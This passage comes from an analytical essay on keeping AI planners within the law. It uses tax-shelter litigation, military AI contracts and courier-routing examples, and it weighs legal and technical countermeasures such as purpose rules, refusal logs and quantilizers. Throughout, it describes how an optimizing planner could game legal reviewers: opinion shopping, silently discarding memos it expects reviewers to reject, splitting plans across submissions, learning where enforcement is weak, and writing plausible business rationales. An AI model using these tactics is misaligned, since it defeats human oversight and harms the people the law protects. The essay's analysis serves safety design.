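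The department designated Anthropic under two statutes, and the courts reached different results. On 27 August the California court held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism, and that Anthropic didn't meet the first statute's definition of a supply chain risk. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second statute by two votes to one, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority held that this statute doesn't require a bad motive. According to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the judges asked only whether the department's decision was reasonable, and they resolved ambiguity in the government's favour. Anthropic asked the full court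 to rehear the case, and the government opposed this on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

These rulings concern the designations, so they don't settle what "any lawful use" permits. Strictly, "lawful" is a higher standard than "defensible". But in practice the government's own lawyers apply the term, which doesn't specify whether they must find the best view of the law or only a reasonable one. If they look only for a reasonable one, the contract has the same effect as a defensibility check.

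A contract can make the limits on a military AI system depend on how the law is read. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes terms that allow the department to use OpenAI's system for "all lawful purposes", but not to independently direct autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". This limit is only as strict as the rules it refers to, and the department writes some of them. Its directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and "appropriate" is open to interpretation.

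OpenAI maintains that the contract locks in the laws and policies in force when it was signed. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) argues that the published wording doesn't do this, citing Supreme Court precedent and a leading treatise on contracts. Even if OpenAI is right, a contract that fixes the text of a law doesn't fix its interpretation, as the changing readings of "hostilities" show.

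On 2 March OpenAI added a term that prohibits deliberate surveillance of Americans, including surveillance using personal data bought from companies, a practice Amodei had described as legal. The new term is more specific than "lawful" and leaves less to interpretation, although "deliberate" may not cover data that a system collects by accident.

OpenAI also relies on controls that don't depend on the meaning of "lawful". It runs its models only in the cloud, with its own safety filters and cleared staff involved. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device itself. But a planning system that proposes strikes for officers to approve can run in the cloud, and the published terms don't prohibit lawful use of one.

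## Legal countermeasures: higher standards, purpose rules and disclosure

Legislatures and tax authorities have spent decades trying to stop well-advised people from working at the edge of the law. An organisation that builds a legal check for an AI system could borrow most of their remedies. Tax law provides the best evidence on how these remedies work, because the people they target search hard for ways around them and courts publish rulings on some of their attempts.

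### Raising the threshold

The simplest remedy is to require more legal support. In the worked example with acts A to E, raising the threshold from one third to one half makes the system choose C instead of D. The chance that the chosen act is unlawful falls from 65 to 45 per cent, and the mission score falls from 25 points to 17. With a threshold of nine in ten, the system has to choose A, which has a 10 per cent chance of being unlawful. Wherever the designers set the threshold, the system still chooses an act that only just meets it.

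Raising the required probability that an act is lawful can still be worthwhile. If every unlawful act did the same harm, raising it from one third to one half would prevent about 31 per cent of the expected harm. A threshold above one half also stops a planner from relying on two contradictory readings of the same rule, because they can't both be more likely than not. But a higher threshold blocks some lawful acts. If 100 acts each had a 40 per cent chance of being lawful, a threshold of one half would block all of them, including about 40 that courts would have allowed.

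These gains depend on honest estimates. If the reviewer interprets the evidence more generously under a stricter standard, as the tax practitioners in Cuccia, Hackenbrack and Nelson's study did, D can pass again and the change achieves nothing.

A stricter standard can also be hard to keep in place. In 2007 Congress required paid tax preparers to believe that an undisclosed position was more likely than not correct, while their clients needed only substantial authority. Preparers complained that this put them in conflict with their clients, and in 2008 Congress lowered the preparers' standard to match.

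### The economic substance doctrine

A purpose rule denies legal effect to an act that fits the wording of the law but defeats its purpose. The main example in American tax law is the economic substance doctrine, which courts developed from Evelyn Gregory's case. Congress wrote the doctrine into section 7701(o) of the tax code in 2010.

Where the doctrine is relevant, a transaction must pass a two-part test. It must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position, apart from its effect on her federal income tax, and she must have a substantial purpose for it other than that effect. If it fails either part, she loses the tax benefit.

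She also owes a penalty of 20 per cent of the underpayment, or 40 per cent if she did not disclose the transaction. According to Mondaq's *Threshold Relevancy Determination Rejected*, she can't avoid this penalty by showing reasonable cause, so even a confident opinion letter won't protect her. The taxpayer in the earlier example, who underpaid by $50,000, would owe a penalty of $20,000 instead of $10,000 for an undisclosed scheme without substance.

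In *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States of America* (2026), the Tenth Circuit applied the doctrine to a scheme that complied with the wording of the law. The 2017 tax reform taxed American companies each year on most earnings of the foreign subsidiaries they controlled, and let them deduct dividends paid from the limited earnings it exempted. A company that sold a subsidiary could treat its gain as a dividend, up to the amount of the subsidiary's earnings. But only a shareholder that owned the subsidiary on the last day of the tax year owed the annual tax, so a company that sold a few days earlier could avoid the tax and still claim the deduction.

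Liberty Global, a telecommunications company, planned to exploit this gap through "Project Soy", which went through 16 versions. In December 2018, its companies issued certificates and debt to one another that gave a Belgian subsidiary $4.8 billion in earnings on paper. Liberty Global then sold its interest in the subsidiary to its own British parent and claimed a deduction for the entire $2.4 billion gain. The plan's four steps all took place within four days.

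The Treasury closed the gap with a retroactive regulation before Liberty Global filed its return. The company sued for a refund of nearly $110 million, and the trial court struck down the regulation because the Treasury had skipped the required public consultation. Liberty Global still lost, because the court then applied the economic substance doctrine, a general rule about a transaction's purpose.

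On appeal, the government did not dispute that each step complied with the code's wording. Liberty Global had already admitted that the first three steps did not meaningfully change its economic position and had no substantial purpose besides tax. The judges voted two to one to uphold the decision to disregard those steps, which left the whole gain taxable.

The company also argued that some steps were basic business transactions and therefore exempt. The majority replied that the doctrine applied to the series as a whole, because otherwise advisers would soon "inoculate" their schemes by including a few ordinary steps. A reviewer who judges acts one at a time can be misled in the same way.

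In August 2026 the full court voted nine to three not to rehear the case, according to Colorado Politics' *10th Circuit rejects invitation for full-court review of tax-avoidance case* (2026). In November the company said it would ask the Supreme Court to review the case. McDermott Will & Schulte's *Latest Tax Updates* (2026) reports that the government is separately trying to collect about $284 million in tax and penalties from the company for 2018.

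### What a purpose rule costs

Judge Allison Eid, who dissented, thought the majority had given the government a "blank check" to attack any transaction it disliked. The statute applies the test only where the doctrine is "relevant", and she argued that failing the test isn't enough to make the doctrine relevant. In her view, it is relevant only when the tax benefit depends on an economic fact, such as whether the taxpayer really suffered a "loss" or owed a "debt".

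She argues that Congress often wants people to act for tax reasons. For example, it offers credits for clean energy investments that might be unprofitable without them, and it lets businesses choose their tax classification. She worries that requiring a purpose besides tax could defeat such provisions. The majority accepted that Congress can grant a benefit for economically meaningless acts, but found no sign that it had done so here.

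In *Patel* (2025), the Tax Court agreed with Eid that the statute requires courts to decide relevance separately, but it found the doctrine relevant and ruled for the IRS. Mondaq's *Court Wins Give IRS Stronger Hand On Economic Substance* warns that courts may now apply different thresholds to taxpayers in different parts of the country. The law firm Davis Polk complains that the Liberty Global decision offers no meaningful guidance, and the National Taxpayers Union's *Liberty Global Decision Needs Full Attention of Tenth Circuit* calls the IRS's approach "I know it when I see it". These critics have interests in the matter, but the law has become less certain. A law's purpose is also open to interpretation, so people who want to obey the law have to guess at it.

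The severe penalty may also have made officials reluctant to use the rule. Until 2022, IRS staff needed an executive's approval to raise the codified doctrine. Crowe's *Codified Economic Substance* reports that the IRS appears to have used the doctrine more since dropping that requirement.

To pass the first part of the new test, an optimizer would add the smallest real economic change that a court might call meaningful, such as a modest investment with some risk of loss. To pass the second, it would produce evidence of a business purpose. After the Liberty Global ruling, Mondaq's article on the relevance question advised companies to record business reasons consistently in memos, slides and press releases, and to avoid project names that reveal a tax aim. Some of this advice encourages companies to start from a real business need, but renaming Project Soy would not have changed its economics.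 With very little compute, a language model could write a plausible business rationale for every plan.

The first part of the test is therefore more useful against an automated planner, since real economic change costs money and producing text doesn't. That cost makes some schemes unprofitable, even if the planner keeps some advantage. Liberty Global doesn't show how well the test works against a planner that disputes the facts, because the company conceded them. Federico and Marshall (2026), in *Documenting Business Purpose After IRS' 10th Circ. Win*, note that this concession set the case apart from other recent ones.

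In the courier example, a purpose rule might say that a stop counts as loading only if the driver moves goods during most of it. The software could respond by having drivers carry parcels out one at a time. But that would deliver fewer parcels per hour than waiting for several and carrying them together, so the software would gain less from stretching the rule. In the airline test, stating the policy's purpose in one sentence was enough.

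A purpose rule can tighten a law or loosen it. Section 7701(o) can only take a tax benefit away. A general instruction to interpret laws by their purpose can loosen them, as when officials argued that the War Powers Resolution was meant to protect American troops and so did not cover drone strikes. A designer who wants a restraint should therefore let purpose block a plan that complies with the law's wording, but not permit a plan that violates it.

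### The Martens clause

The law of war has a much older provision that refers to principles behind the written rules. At the Hague peace conference of 1899, delegates could not agree on the status of civilians who took up arms against an occupying army. The Russian delegate, Friedrich Martens, proposed a declaration to cover what the treaty left open, and later treaties repeated it in various forms. Under the version in Additional Protocol I, people in cases that no treaty covers remain protected by principles drawn from custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience".

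At a minimum, the clause means that an act isn't lawful just because no treaty prohibits it. A planner that proposed a new weapon could not defend it just by pointing out that no treaty mentioned it. Lawyers disagree about what else the clause does. On the narrowest view, it only restates that customary law still applies to matters treaties don't cover. Others use humanity and public conscience to choose between readings of an existing rule. On the broadest view, those two standards can make an act unlawful even if no treaty or custom prohibits it.

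The International Court of Justice addressed the dispute in 1996, after the UN General Assembly asked whether using nuclear weapons could be lawful. Britain argued that the clause didn't prohibit anything by itself, so opponents of the weapons had to identify a customary rule. Russia argued that later treaties had made the clause unnecessary. Judge Mohamed Shahabuddeen, in dissent, thought the clause had legal force of its own. The court affirmed that the clause still applied and called it an effective response to rapid changes in military technology, but did not settle how much it could prohibit.

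The clause is a weaker restraint than section 7701(o) because it has no defined test and no tribunal routinely applies it. It also addresses cases that treaties don't cover, whereas Liberty Global exploited rules that did cover its transactions. In the oil depot example, the Protocol already defines a military objective, so the clause might influence how someone reads that definition but would not clearly override a permissive reading. States also resist duties drawn from such general principles, as they did when the Red Cross asserted a duty to use the least harmful means.

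### Disclosure

Disclosure rules make people tell the authorities when they rely on a doubtful position. American taxpayers must disclose "reportable transactions" to the IRS. Some are schemes the IRS has listed as abusive. It identifies others partly by how advisers sell them, for example under a promise of confidentiality or with a fee refund if the tax benefit fails. The IRS can recognise these signs without understanding the scheme in advance.

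The U.S. *Internal Revenue Code* imposes a 20 per cent penalty on an understatement of tax that results from a listed transaction, or from another reportable transaction with a significant tax-avoidance purpose. The penalty rises to 30 per cent if the taxpayer didn't disclose the transaction.

The larger effect of disclosure is to make review more likely. In the version of the worked example where losing in court forfeits the gain, an act worth W that has probability p of being lawful has an expected value of W × (1 − a(1 − p)), where a is the chance that a court examines it. If courts examine 10 per cent of acts, the system chooses E, the most doubtful. At 60 per cent it chooses D, and it chooses B only above about 91 per cent. Disclosure helps if officials read what people disclose and act on it.

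Planners can avoid disclosure by staying just outside the reporting categories. Under early rules described in the Senate Finance Committee's *Tax Shelter Transparency Act* (2002), taxpayers had to disclose a listed transaction only if they expected it to save more than $1 million in tax in one year, or more than $2 million over several, so a planner could keep each scheme below those amounts. The current rules have no dollar minimum for listed transactions.

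The opposite response is to disclose everything. Detailed rules on written tax advice once led advisers to routinely attach disclaimers to their emails, and readers learned nothing from them about any particular piece of advice. The IRS withdrew those rules in 2014, and the Journal of Accountancy reports that they were widely considered unworkable. A planning system could attach a warning to every plan even more easily. A useful disclosure would have to include the doubtful reading, an estimate of its chance of being upheld and the best argument against it.

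The planner should also log every refusal. American tax disclosure forms don't require taxpayers to report how many advisers declined to give an opinion, so opinion shopping can stay hidden. In the earlier example, an approval from the first reviewer meant a 90 per cent chance that the position was strong. That chance falls to 50 per cent if one reviewer refused before another approved, and to 10 per cent if two refused first.

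A log makes this calculation possible, but it covers only formal requests. A planner that has learned to predict the reviewer's verdict can discard memos it expects to be rejected before submitting them, leaving a single approval in the log. Designers would also need to record the discarded memos, which could number in the thousands for each plan.

### Who may give the opinion, and on what basis

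Since October 2004, taxpayers have been unable to use advice from a "disqualified" adviser as a defence against the reportable-transaction penalty. An adviser is disqualified if, for example, she helped organise or sell the scheme and gave material advice on it, if someone who did so pays her for her work on it, or if her fee depends on the tax benefit being upheld. Even an eligible adviser's opinion is disqualified if it rests on unreasonable assumptions or ignores relevant facts. These rules exclude opinions like KPMG's letters for BLIPS, a shelter the firm both sold and defended.

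Courts had already begun to scrutinize such opinions. Long Term Capital Holdings, a partnership connected with a hedge fund, claimed a loss of about $100 million on shares worth about $1 million. It had opinions from two prominent law firms. In August 2004, a federal court in Connecticut found that the transaction had no economic substance and no business purpose except avoiding tax. The court also rejected the partnership's reliance on the second firm's opinion.

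According to the Corporate Counsel Business Journal, the written opinion arrived more than eight months after the partnership filed its return. The lawyers assumed a business purpose and an expected profit because the client had told them to, and they discussed no decisions from the federal appeals court that covered the partnership's home. The judge thought the opinion read like advocacy. The journal objected that the ruling unreasonably burdened clients by requiring them to check their own lawyers' research. That objection is fair for an ordinary taxpayer but weaker for an organisation that controls both the planner and the reviewer.

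Professional rules apply similar limits to advisers. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) bars a tax practitioner from relying on advice from someone she should know is unqualified or has a prohibited conflict of interest. FindLaw reproduces a related rule against relying unreasonably on a client's statements.

For an automated planner, these rules would disqualify any reviewer whose training rewarded it for approving plans. They would also require the reviewer to check important facts against a source the planner can't edit, such as the van's location records. An AI reviewer's approval could lapse if the planner misstated or omitted a material fact when requesting it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Substantial understatement of income tax* sets a similar condition for taxpayers, who can treat a favourable IRS ruling addressed to them as substantial authority unless they misstated or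 omitted a material fact in their request.

Formal independence doesn't remove every incentive to be lenient. An outside law firm paid a fixed fee may still want more work from the same client, and a company may replace an AI reviewer that rejects too many plans. The optimizer could then go as far as the most lenient qualified reviewer allows.

When American tax advisers judge a position, they must also ignore the chance that nobody will audit the return. Otherwise, if the IRS examined only one return in 40, a claim with a 20 per cent chance in court could look 98 per cent safe. Advisers have been allowed to consider the chance of a settlement since 2014, because the Treasury thought the old ban might stop them from giving clients complete advice, according to The Tax Adviser.

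The rule controls the legal estimate, but a client can still compare the gain with the risk of being caught, as Ritchie's memo on registering OPIS did. A designer could also keep the odds of detection out of the planner's reward. If the system had to value every act as though a court would certainly examine it, it would choose B instead of E in the calculation above. This is difficult when the system learns from experience, because undetected violations look like successes in its records. It can therefore learn where enforcement is weak even if nobody gives it an audit rate.

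### Publication and later review

Publishing legal opinions mainly addresses interpretive drift. It lets outsiders see and challenge the readings they contain, which should speed up correction and keep drift at a lower level in the long run.

Disclosure has a mixed record. The Pentagon changed its position on presuming civilian status in 2023, after years of criticism of its published manual. But the Obama administration's reading of "hostilities" was public too, and Congress's objections didn't stop the Libya operation. Publication lets critics challenge a legal reading, but someone still needs the power to correct it.

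Governments have good reasons to keep some military legal advice secret. An opinion may reveal sources, targets or plans. An enemy that knows exactly when an army will hold fire can move its fighters accordingly, and lawyers who expect publication may write less candidly or avoid putting their advice in writing. These reasons apply more strongly to the facts of an operation than to the interpretation of a statute. The Justice Department published a redacted opinion on the Maduro raid, but not its opinion on the boat strikes. If even the interpretation is too sensitive to publish, lawyers with security clearance who don't answer to the commander could review it.

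An automated planner could keep a public register of the readings of law it relies on, leaving out the plans. If a court or an outside reviewer rejected a reading, the operator could find every current plan that depended on it and check those plans again. The planner's own approvals should not count in this review, just as a tax adviser's opinion doesn't count as authority.

Later review can be very slow. In the Tenth Circuit's *Blum v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2026), a couple were still fighting the consequences of a $78.5 million loss from a tax shelter called BLIPS in the 1999 tax year. They lost in November 2026 on a question about deadlines and owe about $22 million in taxes and penalties.

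### Which link each remedy breaks

The table matches each remedy to the part of the original argument it affects.

| Remedy | Link it weakens or breaks | Where an optimizer would go next |
|---|---|---|
| Higher threshold | Narrows the range of readings that pass, but the check still treats all of them alike | The new threshold, or a more generous estimate |
| Purpose rule with penalties | Permissive readings no longer allow as many extra acts, and those acts pay less | The least real change that counts as meaningful |
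| Disclosure | The check no longer treats all passing readings alike, and doubtful acts pay less if officials respond | Just outside the reporting categories, or disclosure of everything |
| Log of refusals | Repeated searching no longer produces a clean-looking approval | Private prediction of the reviewer's verdict |
| Disqualified advisers | The planner can't search among reviewers with a stake in approval | The most lenient reviewer who qualifies |
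| Ignoring audit odds | None directly, but it stops weak enforcement from passing for legal support | Weak enforcement learned from past outcomes |
| Publication and later review | Accepted readings no longer support the next one unchallenged | Work that stays secret |

Penalties, disclosure and later review all depend on what happens after the act. They would put much less pressure on a military planner, so a legal check on its plans would have to rely more on steps the reviewer can take beforehand: applying a higher threshold and a purpose rule, verifying the facts independently, and seeing every earlier refusal.

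## Technical countermeasures: changing the training, the search and the review

Engineers can change how they train a planner, how widely it searches, and what its reviewer has to decide. These changes take effect before anyone acts, but they all reduce mission success to some degree, and a planner that searches hard will find any gaps they leave.

### Fixing the reading before the goal is known

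Suppose the courier company hires a traffic lawyer in January, for a fixed fee, and installs its planning software in March. Before the software is installed, she defines "loading" in writing as the time it takes to move goods between the van and a building, plus up to two minutes for someone to answer the door. The software has to use her definition, so it can search for better schedules but not for a better reading. Premise 2 of the numbered argument, that the check accepts every reading above the threshold, is then false.

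Having a lawyer settle the open legal questions helps because she doesn't know the mission. Suppose the law leaves ten questions open, each with two equally good answers. A planner that picks the answers after it knows the mission gets the favourable one all ten times. If a lawyer picks them without knowing the mission, the planner gets about five favourable answers.

This works best where nobody can predict which reading will favor the client. Treating a payment between two companies as interest on a loan rather than a dividend may lower a taxpayer's bill one year and raise it the next. But a courier company always gains from looser parking rules, and an army nearly always gains from looser targeting rules. In those fields the reviewer can guess what the client wants before anyone announces a mission, so her pay and promotion must also not depend on her answer.

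Her definition will have gaps too. For example, the city might later install parcel lockers that take four minutes to open. If the software decides whether that wait counts as loading, it is again choosing between readings, though on a smaller scale. If it asks the lawyer, she now knows which answer the company wants. The company could mix the question with others where a loose answer would hurt it, and apply her answers only to schedules it hasn't yet drafted.

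A designer could instead fix the method of interpretation, which takes less work. Kolt and colleagues list this among the decisions that designers of law-abiding systems have to make. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), which summarises discussions among more than forty scholars, describes a choice between a textualist system, which keeps to a law's wording, and a purposivist one, which looks to its aim. Fixing the method removes one way of shopping for a favourable interpretation, but He and colleagues found that AI judges told to use the same method could still disagree.

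### Requiring an act to be lawful under every serious reading

An ordinary defensibility check permits an act if any one passing reading allows it. The designer can reverse this and permit an act only if every reading with at least some level of support, s, allows it. In the earlier notation, the permitted set becomes

I(s) = the intersection of A(r) over every reading r with d(r) ≥ s.

A permissive reading then gains the planner nothing by itself, because the strictest reading that counts sets the limit.

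The table shows why the support level matters. Here a reading's support is the chance that a court would adopt exactly that reading, so the invented figures add up to 100 per cent.

| What counts as "loading" | Support |
|---|---|
| Lifting goods in or out of the van, but not carrying them anywhere | 2% |
| Moving goods between the van and a building | 60% |
| The same, plus waits at the counter | 28% |
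| The same, plus waits for a customer to come home | 10% |

If every reading counts, the one in the top row stops all deliveries, even though a court would adopt it only 2 per cent of the time. Under that reading, a driver may lift a parcel out of the van but can't carry it to the door. With s at 5 per cent, the reading drops out and ordinary deliveries, which have a 98 per cent chance of being lawful, go ahead. Waits at the counter remain forbidden, because the 60 per cent reading doesn't allow them.

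The support level can also be too high. At 70 per cent, no reading in the table counts, so an act has no conditions to meet. A program that follows the formula literally would then permit everything, including the driver's lunch stop. The best-supported reading should therefore always count.

Someone can also defeat the rule by splitting one reading into many. Suppose lawyers describe the 60 per cent reading as 15 variants with 4 per cent support each, differing only in how long a driver may stand at the door. The rule ignores every variant because each has less than 5 per cent support, so it allows the counter waits. A safer version discards the strictest readings only as long as their combined support is no more than 5 per cent. Every act in the plan must then be lawful under all the remaining readings, so on this question the whole plan has at least a 95 per cent chance of being lawful.

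Some conflicts have no solution under this rule. One reading of consumer law might require the company to tell a caller where her neighbour left a parcel, while a reading of privacy law forbids it. Saying nothing would violate the first reading, so the software needs an instruction for these cases, such as handing the question to a person.

The rule has serious drawbacks where interpreters disagree. On the 20 most disputed of the 56 rules in He and colleagues' study, requiring all five AI judges to approve would have blocked more than half of the responses. In war, restrictive readings can get soldiers killed. Lawfare gives the example of a weapon that wrongly refuses to engage a lawful target, endangering the troops relying on it.

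The rule also changes the planner's incentives. The planner no longer gains by finding support for a loose reading, but it does gain by persuading the reviewer that a strict one is too implausible to count. An organisation that uses the rule therefore has to keep the planner from influencing its estimates of how much support the strict readings have, much as it would otherwise have to for the loose ones.

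### Limiting the risk of the whole plan

A reviewer who checks legal readings one at a time can approve a plan that is almost certain to break the law somewhere. The direct remedy is to limit the probability that at least one part of the plan is unlawful. Kolt and colleagues mention probabilistic specifications like this and formal guarantees as the two ways to set the level of assurance.

The reviewer can apply a limit on a plan's total legal risk without knowing how the legal questions are related, because the chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is never more than the sum of their separate chances. If the limit is 10 per cent, a plan that raises three questions with risks of 2, 3 and 4 per cent passes, because its total risk is at most 9 per cent.

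The same limit is hard for long plans to meet. If a plan raises 50 questions and each answer is 99 per cent safe, the risks add up to 50 per cent. If the risks are independent, the true figure is still about 39 per cent. To keep the sum within the limit, the answers would have to be 99.8 per cent safe on average, which lawyers can rarely promise. The organisation must then accept shorter plans, a higher limit, or separate limits for trivial and serious violations, so that doubts about parking don't use up the allowance for doubts about injury.

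The sum can also be far too pessimistic. Five readings that each have a 60 per cent chance of being wrong add up to 300 per cent, but if all five depend on one disputed point, the true risk is 60 per cent. To estimate the risk more accurately, the reviewer has to know which readings depend on the same point. Lawfare describes a technique that could help, in which researchers draw a legal argument as a graph that links each step to the conclusion it supports. They have done this in areas including US trade secret law and the right to a fair trial in Europe. A graph would show the reviewer that five conclusions rest on one premise. But it would also give the planner a reason to draw links that don't exist, because a plan looks safer when its uncertain readings depend on the same point.

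Optimization still pushes plans to the limit. Suppose the whole plan needs only a one-in-three chance of being lawful. A plan that could previously use five independent readings, each with a 40 per cent chance of being correct, can now use only one, and the planner will choose the most profitable. That is a large improvement, but the plan is still more likely than not to break the law.

The planner can also split a plan into several submissions. Three submissions that each carry a 10 per cent risk may pass, even if a single plan containing all the same acts would fail. To prevent this, the organisation could limit the total risk for each mission and count every submission towards that limit. It would then have to decide what happens when a mission reaches the limit before it is finished.

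### Subtracting legal doubt from the reward

Designers can also penalise the system for choosing legally doubtful acts. In the earlier example with acts A to E, a weak penalty led the system to choose E, the most doubtful act. A penalty works better alongside a threshold. With a threshold of one half and no penalty, the system chooses C. With a loss of 21 and no threshold, it chooses E. With both, it chooses A. The threshold excludes the two acts whose high value would have outweighed the penalty, and the penalty then favours the safest of the rest.

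A penalty for doubt makes the reviewer's estimates far more important than a threshold does. Under a threshold of one third, an estimate of 55 per cent has the same effect as one of 90, but under a penalty every percentage point changes a plan's score. The estimates therefore need to be calibrated, meaning that about 70 per cent of the positions given a 70 per cent chance of winning do win.

With a loss of 40, for example, the system chose act A, which scored 6. If the reviewer mistakenly estimates act D's chance of being lawful at 65 per cent instead of 35, D's score rises from −1 to 11 and the system chooses D instead of A.

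Even small random errors in a reviewer's estimates matter when the system has many plans to choose from. Suppose 100 plans are equally valuable and each has a 50 per cent chance of being lawful. The reviewer's estimates are right on average, with a typical error of ten percentage points. If the system picks the plan with the highest estimate, it picks the one with the largest error in its favour. That plan will appear to have about a 75 per cent chance of being lawful, though its real chance is still 50. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of AI agents, treats this as one form of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once someone optimizes for it.

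A partial remedy is to have a fresh reviewer assess the winning plan. If her errors are independent of the first reviewer's, her estimate will average about 50 per cent.

Designers can train a reviewer to give honest probabilities by penalising the squared difference between her estimate and the outcome, which is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Her expected penalty is always lowest when her estimate is honest. For example, if a position has a 40 per cent chance of winning, an estimate of 40 per cent has an expected penalty of 0.4 × 0.6² + 0.6 × 0.4², or 0.24, while an estimate of 70 per cent has one of 0.4 × 0.3² + 0.6 × 0.7², or 0.33.

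This training requires outcomes, but they are scarce in law, and there may be no judgments at all on secret military operations. Parties tend to settle or drop clear cases, so the disputes that reach judgment are unusually close. A hundred judgments are enough to show whether a reviewer's "90 per cent" is roughly right, but too few to distinguish a 1 per cent risk from a 2 per cent one. According to Lawfare, judges' opinions are also poor training data because they often deliberately leave out part of the reasoning that produced them.

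A model's general legal ability is weak evidence that it is well calibrated. According to Lawfare, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B on law school exams in 2022, while the company's o3 earned several A+ grades in spring 2025. Those grades show that models give good answers much more often than they did, but a penalty for doubt also depends on whether a model recognises the questions it is likely to get wrong.

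### Limiting the search

The designs so far change the legal check but let the planner search as hard as it can. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed limiting the search. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of a system that is told to make money on the stock market and gives no weight to whether it causes a crash. Her alternative is a quantilizer, which picks at random from the better actions instead of taking the best one.

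A quantilizer needs a base distribution, a trusted source of ordinary acts with a known frequency for each. The courier company might use the schedules its human dispatchers wrote under supervision. The quantilizer ranks these schedules by mission reward, keeps the top fraction q (the top tenth if q is 0.1), and draws one at random in proportion to its frequency in the base distribution.

Ties at the cut-off need a rule. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives a formula that shares the remaining probability among tied acts according to how common they are in the base.

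This procedure limits harm even if nobody can define the harm. Let P(a) be the probability of act a in the base and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. The acts it keeps have a total base probability of q, so scaling them up to a total of 1 means dividing each by q. The other acts get zero. For every act, therefore,

Q(a) ≤ P(a)/q.

Let h(a) be the harm an act does, which can't be negative. Multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding over all acts gives

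expected harm under Q ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under P.

If dispatchers break the law in one schedule out of 1,000, a quantilizer with q at 0.1 will break it in at most one out of 100 on average. A maximizer has no such limit, because it will choose an illegal schedule every time if that schedule scores highest and passes the check. *Embedded Agency* compares the quantilizer's choice to picking an apple at random from a heap with one rotten apple in it. The pick is very likely to be safe, even though nobody has inspected each apple.

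The guarantee depends on the base distribution. If one in five dispatchers' schedules relied on waits at the counter, and those schedules delivered the most parcels, the top tenth could consist entirely of them. The bound would then be 0.2/0.1, or 200 per cent, which rules out nothing. Similarly, a quantilizer that learned from KPMG's tax shelters would recommend tax shelters. *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where trusted distributions come from. For law, one source is the past conduct of organisations that stayed well inside the limit, but much of that conduct depended on audits and lawsuits that a new mission may lack.

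The base must also stay fixed. If the company retrains it on the quantilizer's own schedules, one violation in 1,000 could become one in 100 after the first round, one in ten after the second, and a violation every time after the third. This is the worst case, because interpretive drift of this kind can raise the violation rate at most tenfold per round.

A planner that makes several choices should also quantilize the whole plan at once. If it quantilizes five choices separately, each with q at 0.1, a particular combination could become 100,000 (10⁵) times as likely as in the base distribution. A combination of doubtful steps that occurred once in a million schedules could then occur once in ten.

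Engineers can get a similar guarantee by limiting the number of drafts. If a model writes ten plans and the software keeps the best, no plan is more than ten times as likely to be chosen as it was to appear in a single draft. An operator who promises to draft ten plans rather than 5,000 is making a measurable safety commitment, provided nobody reruns the software until a better plan appears.

The drawback is lower performance. Suppose the dispatchers' schedules deliver an average of 80 parcels an hour, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5. The top tenth average about 89 parcels and the top hundredth about 93. If an unrestricted search could find a lawful schedule that delivers 110, the quantilizer would almost certainly miss it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects this kind of limit for that reason, arguing that weaker optimization restricts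 all of an agent's planning, including the harmless parts, and is unlikely to be worth the lost performance.

The same paper is more favourable to limiting how far ahead training rewards an agent. In this "myopic" training, an overseer's approval guides each step, and later outcomes don't affect how the model learns to take earlier ones. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2025 that this can prevent multi-step reward hacking. One of their experiments used a programming task in which the tests come before the code.

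Myopic training would give a planner less reason to seek approval for a modest reading of the law today so that it could cite that reading in support of a looser one next month. But this training also makes the overseer's approval part of the reward, so the planner may learn to write steps that look acceptable. It would not solve the problem of reviewers who can be persuaded.

### Swapping the parties

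A reviewer can test for bias by asking whether she would accept the same reading from an adversary. Suppose a rival's van blocks the courier company's depot while the driver waits at a counter across the street. If the company would call that illegal parking, it should not count the same kind of wait by its own drivers as loading.

An organisation can automate the test by giving an AI reviewer two versions of each case, identical except for who benefits, and approving the reading only if both versions pass. Suppose the reviewer approves 30 per cent of weak positions when they help its operator and 10 per cent when they help a rival. At most 10 per cent of weak positions will then pass the test. But if the reviewer approves 95 per cent of strong positions for its operator and 80 per cent for a rival, the test will also reject at least a fifth of the strong ones. Choi and colleagues exposed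 a similar bias by swapping tax rates, which suggests the method can work.

The test suits the law of armed conflict, which binds both sides equally. An army that wants to treat a part-time bomb-maker as a lawful target at all times would have to accept that the enemy may do the same to a civilian who assembles drones for the army at weekends.

Swapping the parties works less well when both gain from the loose reading. Two couriers might allow each other to wait at counters, and two taxpayers might approve each other's shelters. These readings harm the cyclists who have to swerve around the vans and the taxpayers who make up the missing revenue. The reviewer should therefore swap the organisation with whoever the reading harms.

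Some differences between parties are also legally relevant. A police officer with a warrant may search a house that a neighbour may not, so a reviewer who simply swapped the two would wrongly condemn the search. The reviewer has to keep only the relevant differences, and deciding which those are requires interpretation. A planner could exploit this with a reading that only its operator can use, for example that waiting counts as loading for vans with refrigerated lockers. If no rival owns such vans, the company loses nothing by approving the same reading for rivals.

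### Treating the law as a duty

All these designs are meant for a planner that will do anything the check allows. A more ambitious approach is to build an agent that, unlike Holmes's bad man, takes Hart's internal point of view and treats the law as a duty. A small chance of being caught wouldn't make an unlawful act more attractive to it. This would weaken premise 4, because an unlawful act would no longer count as a success, no matter how many parcels it delivered.

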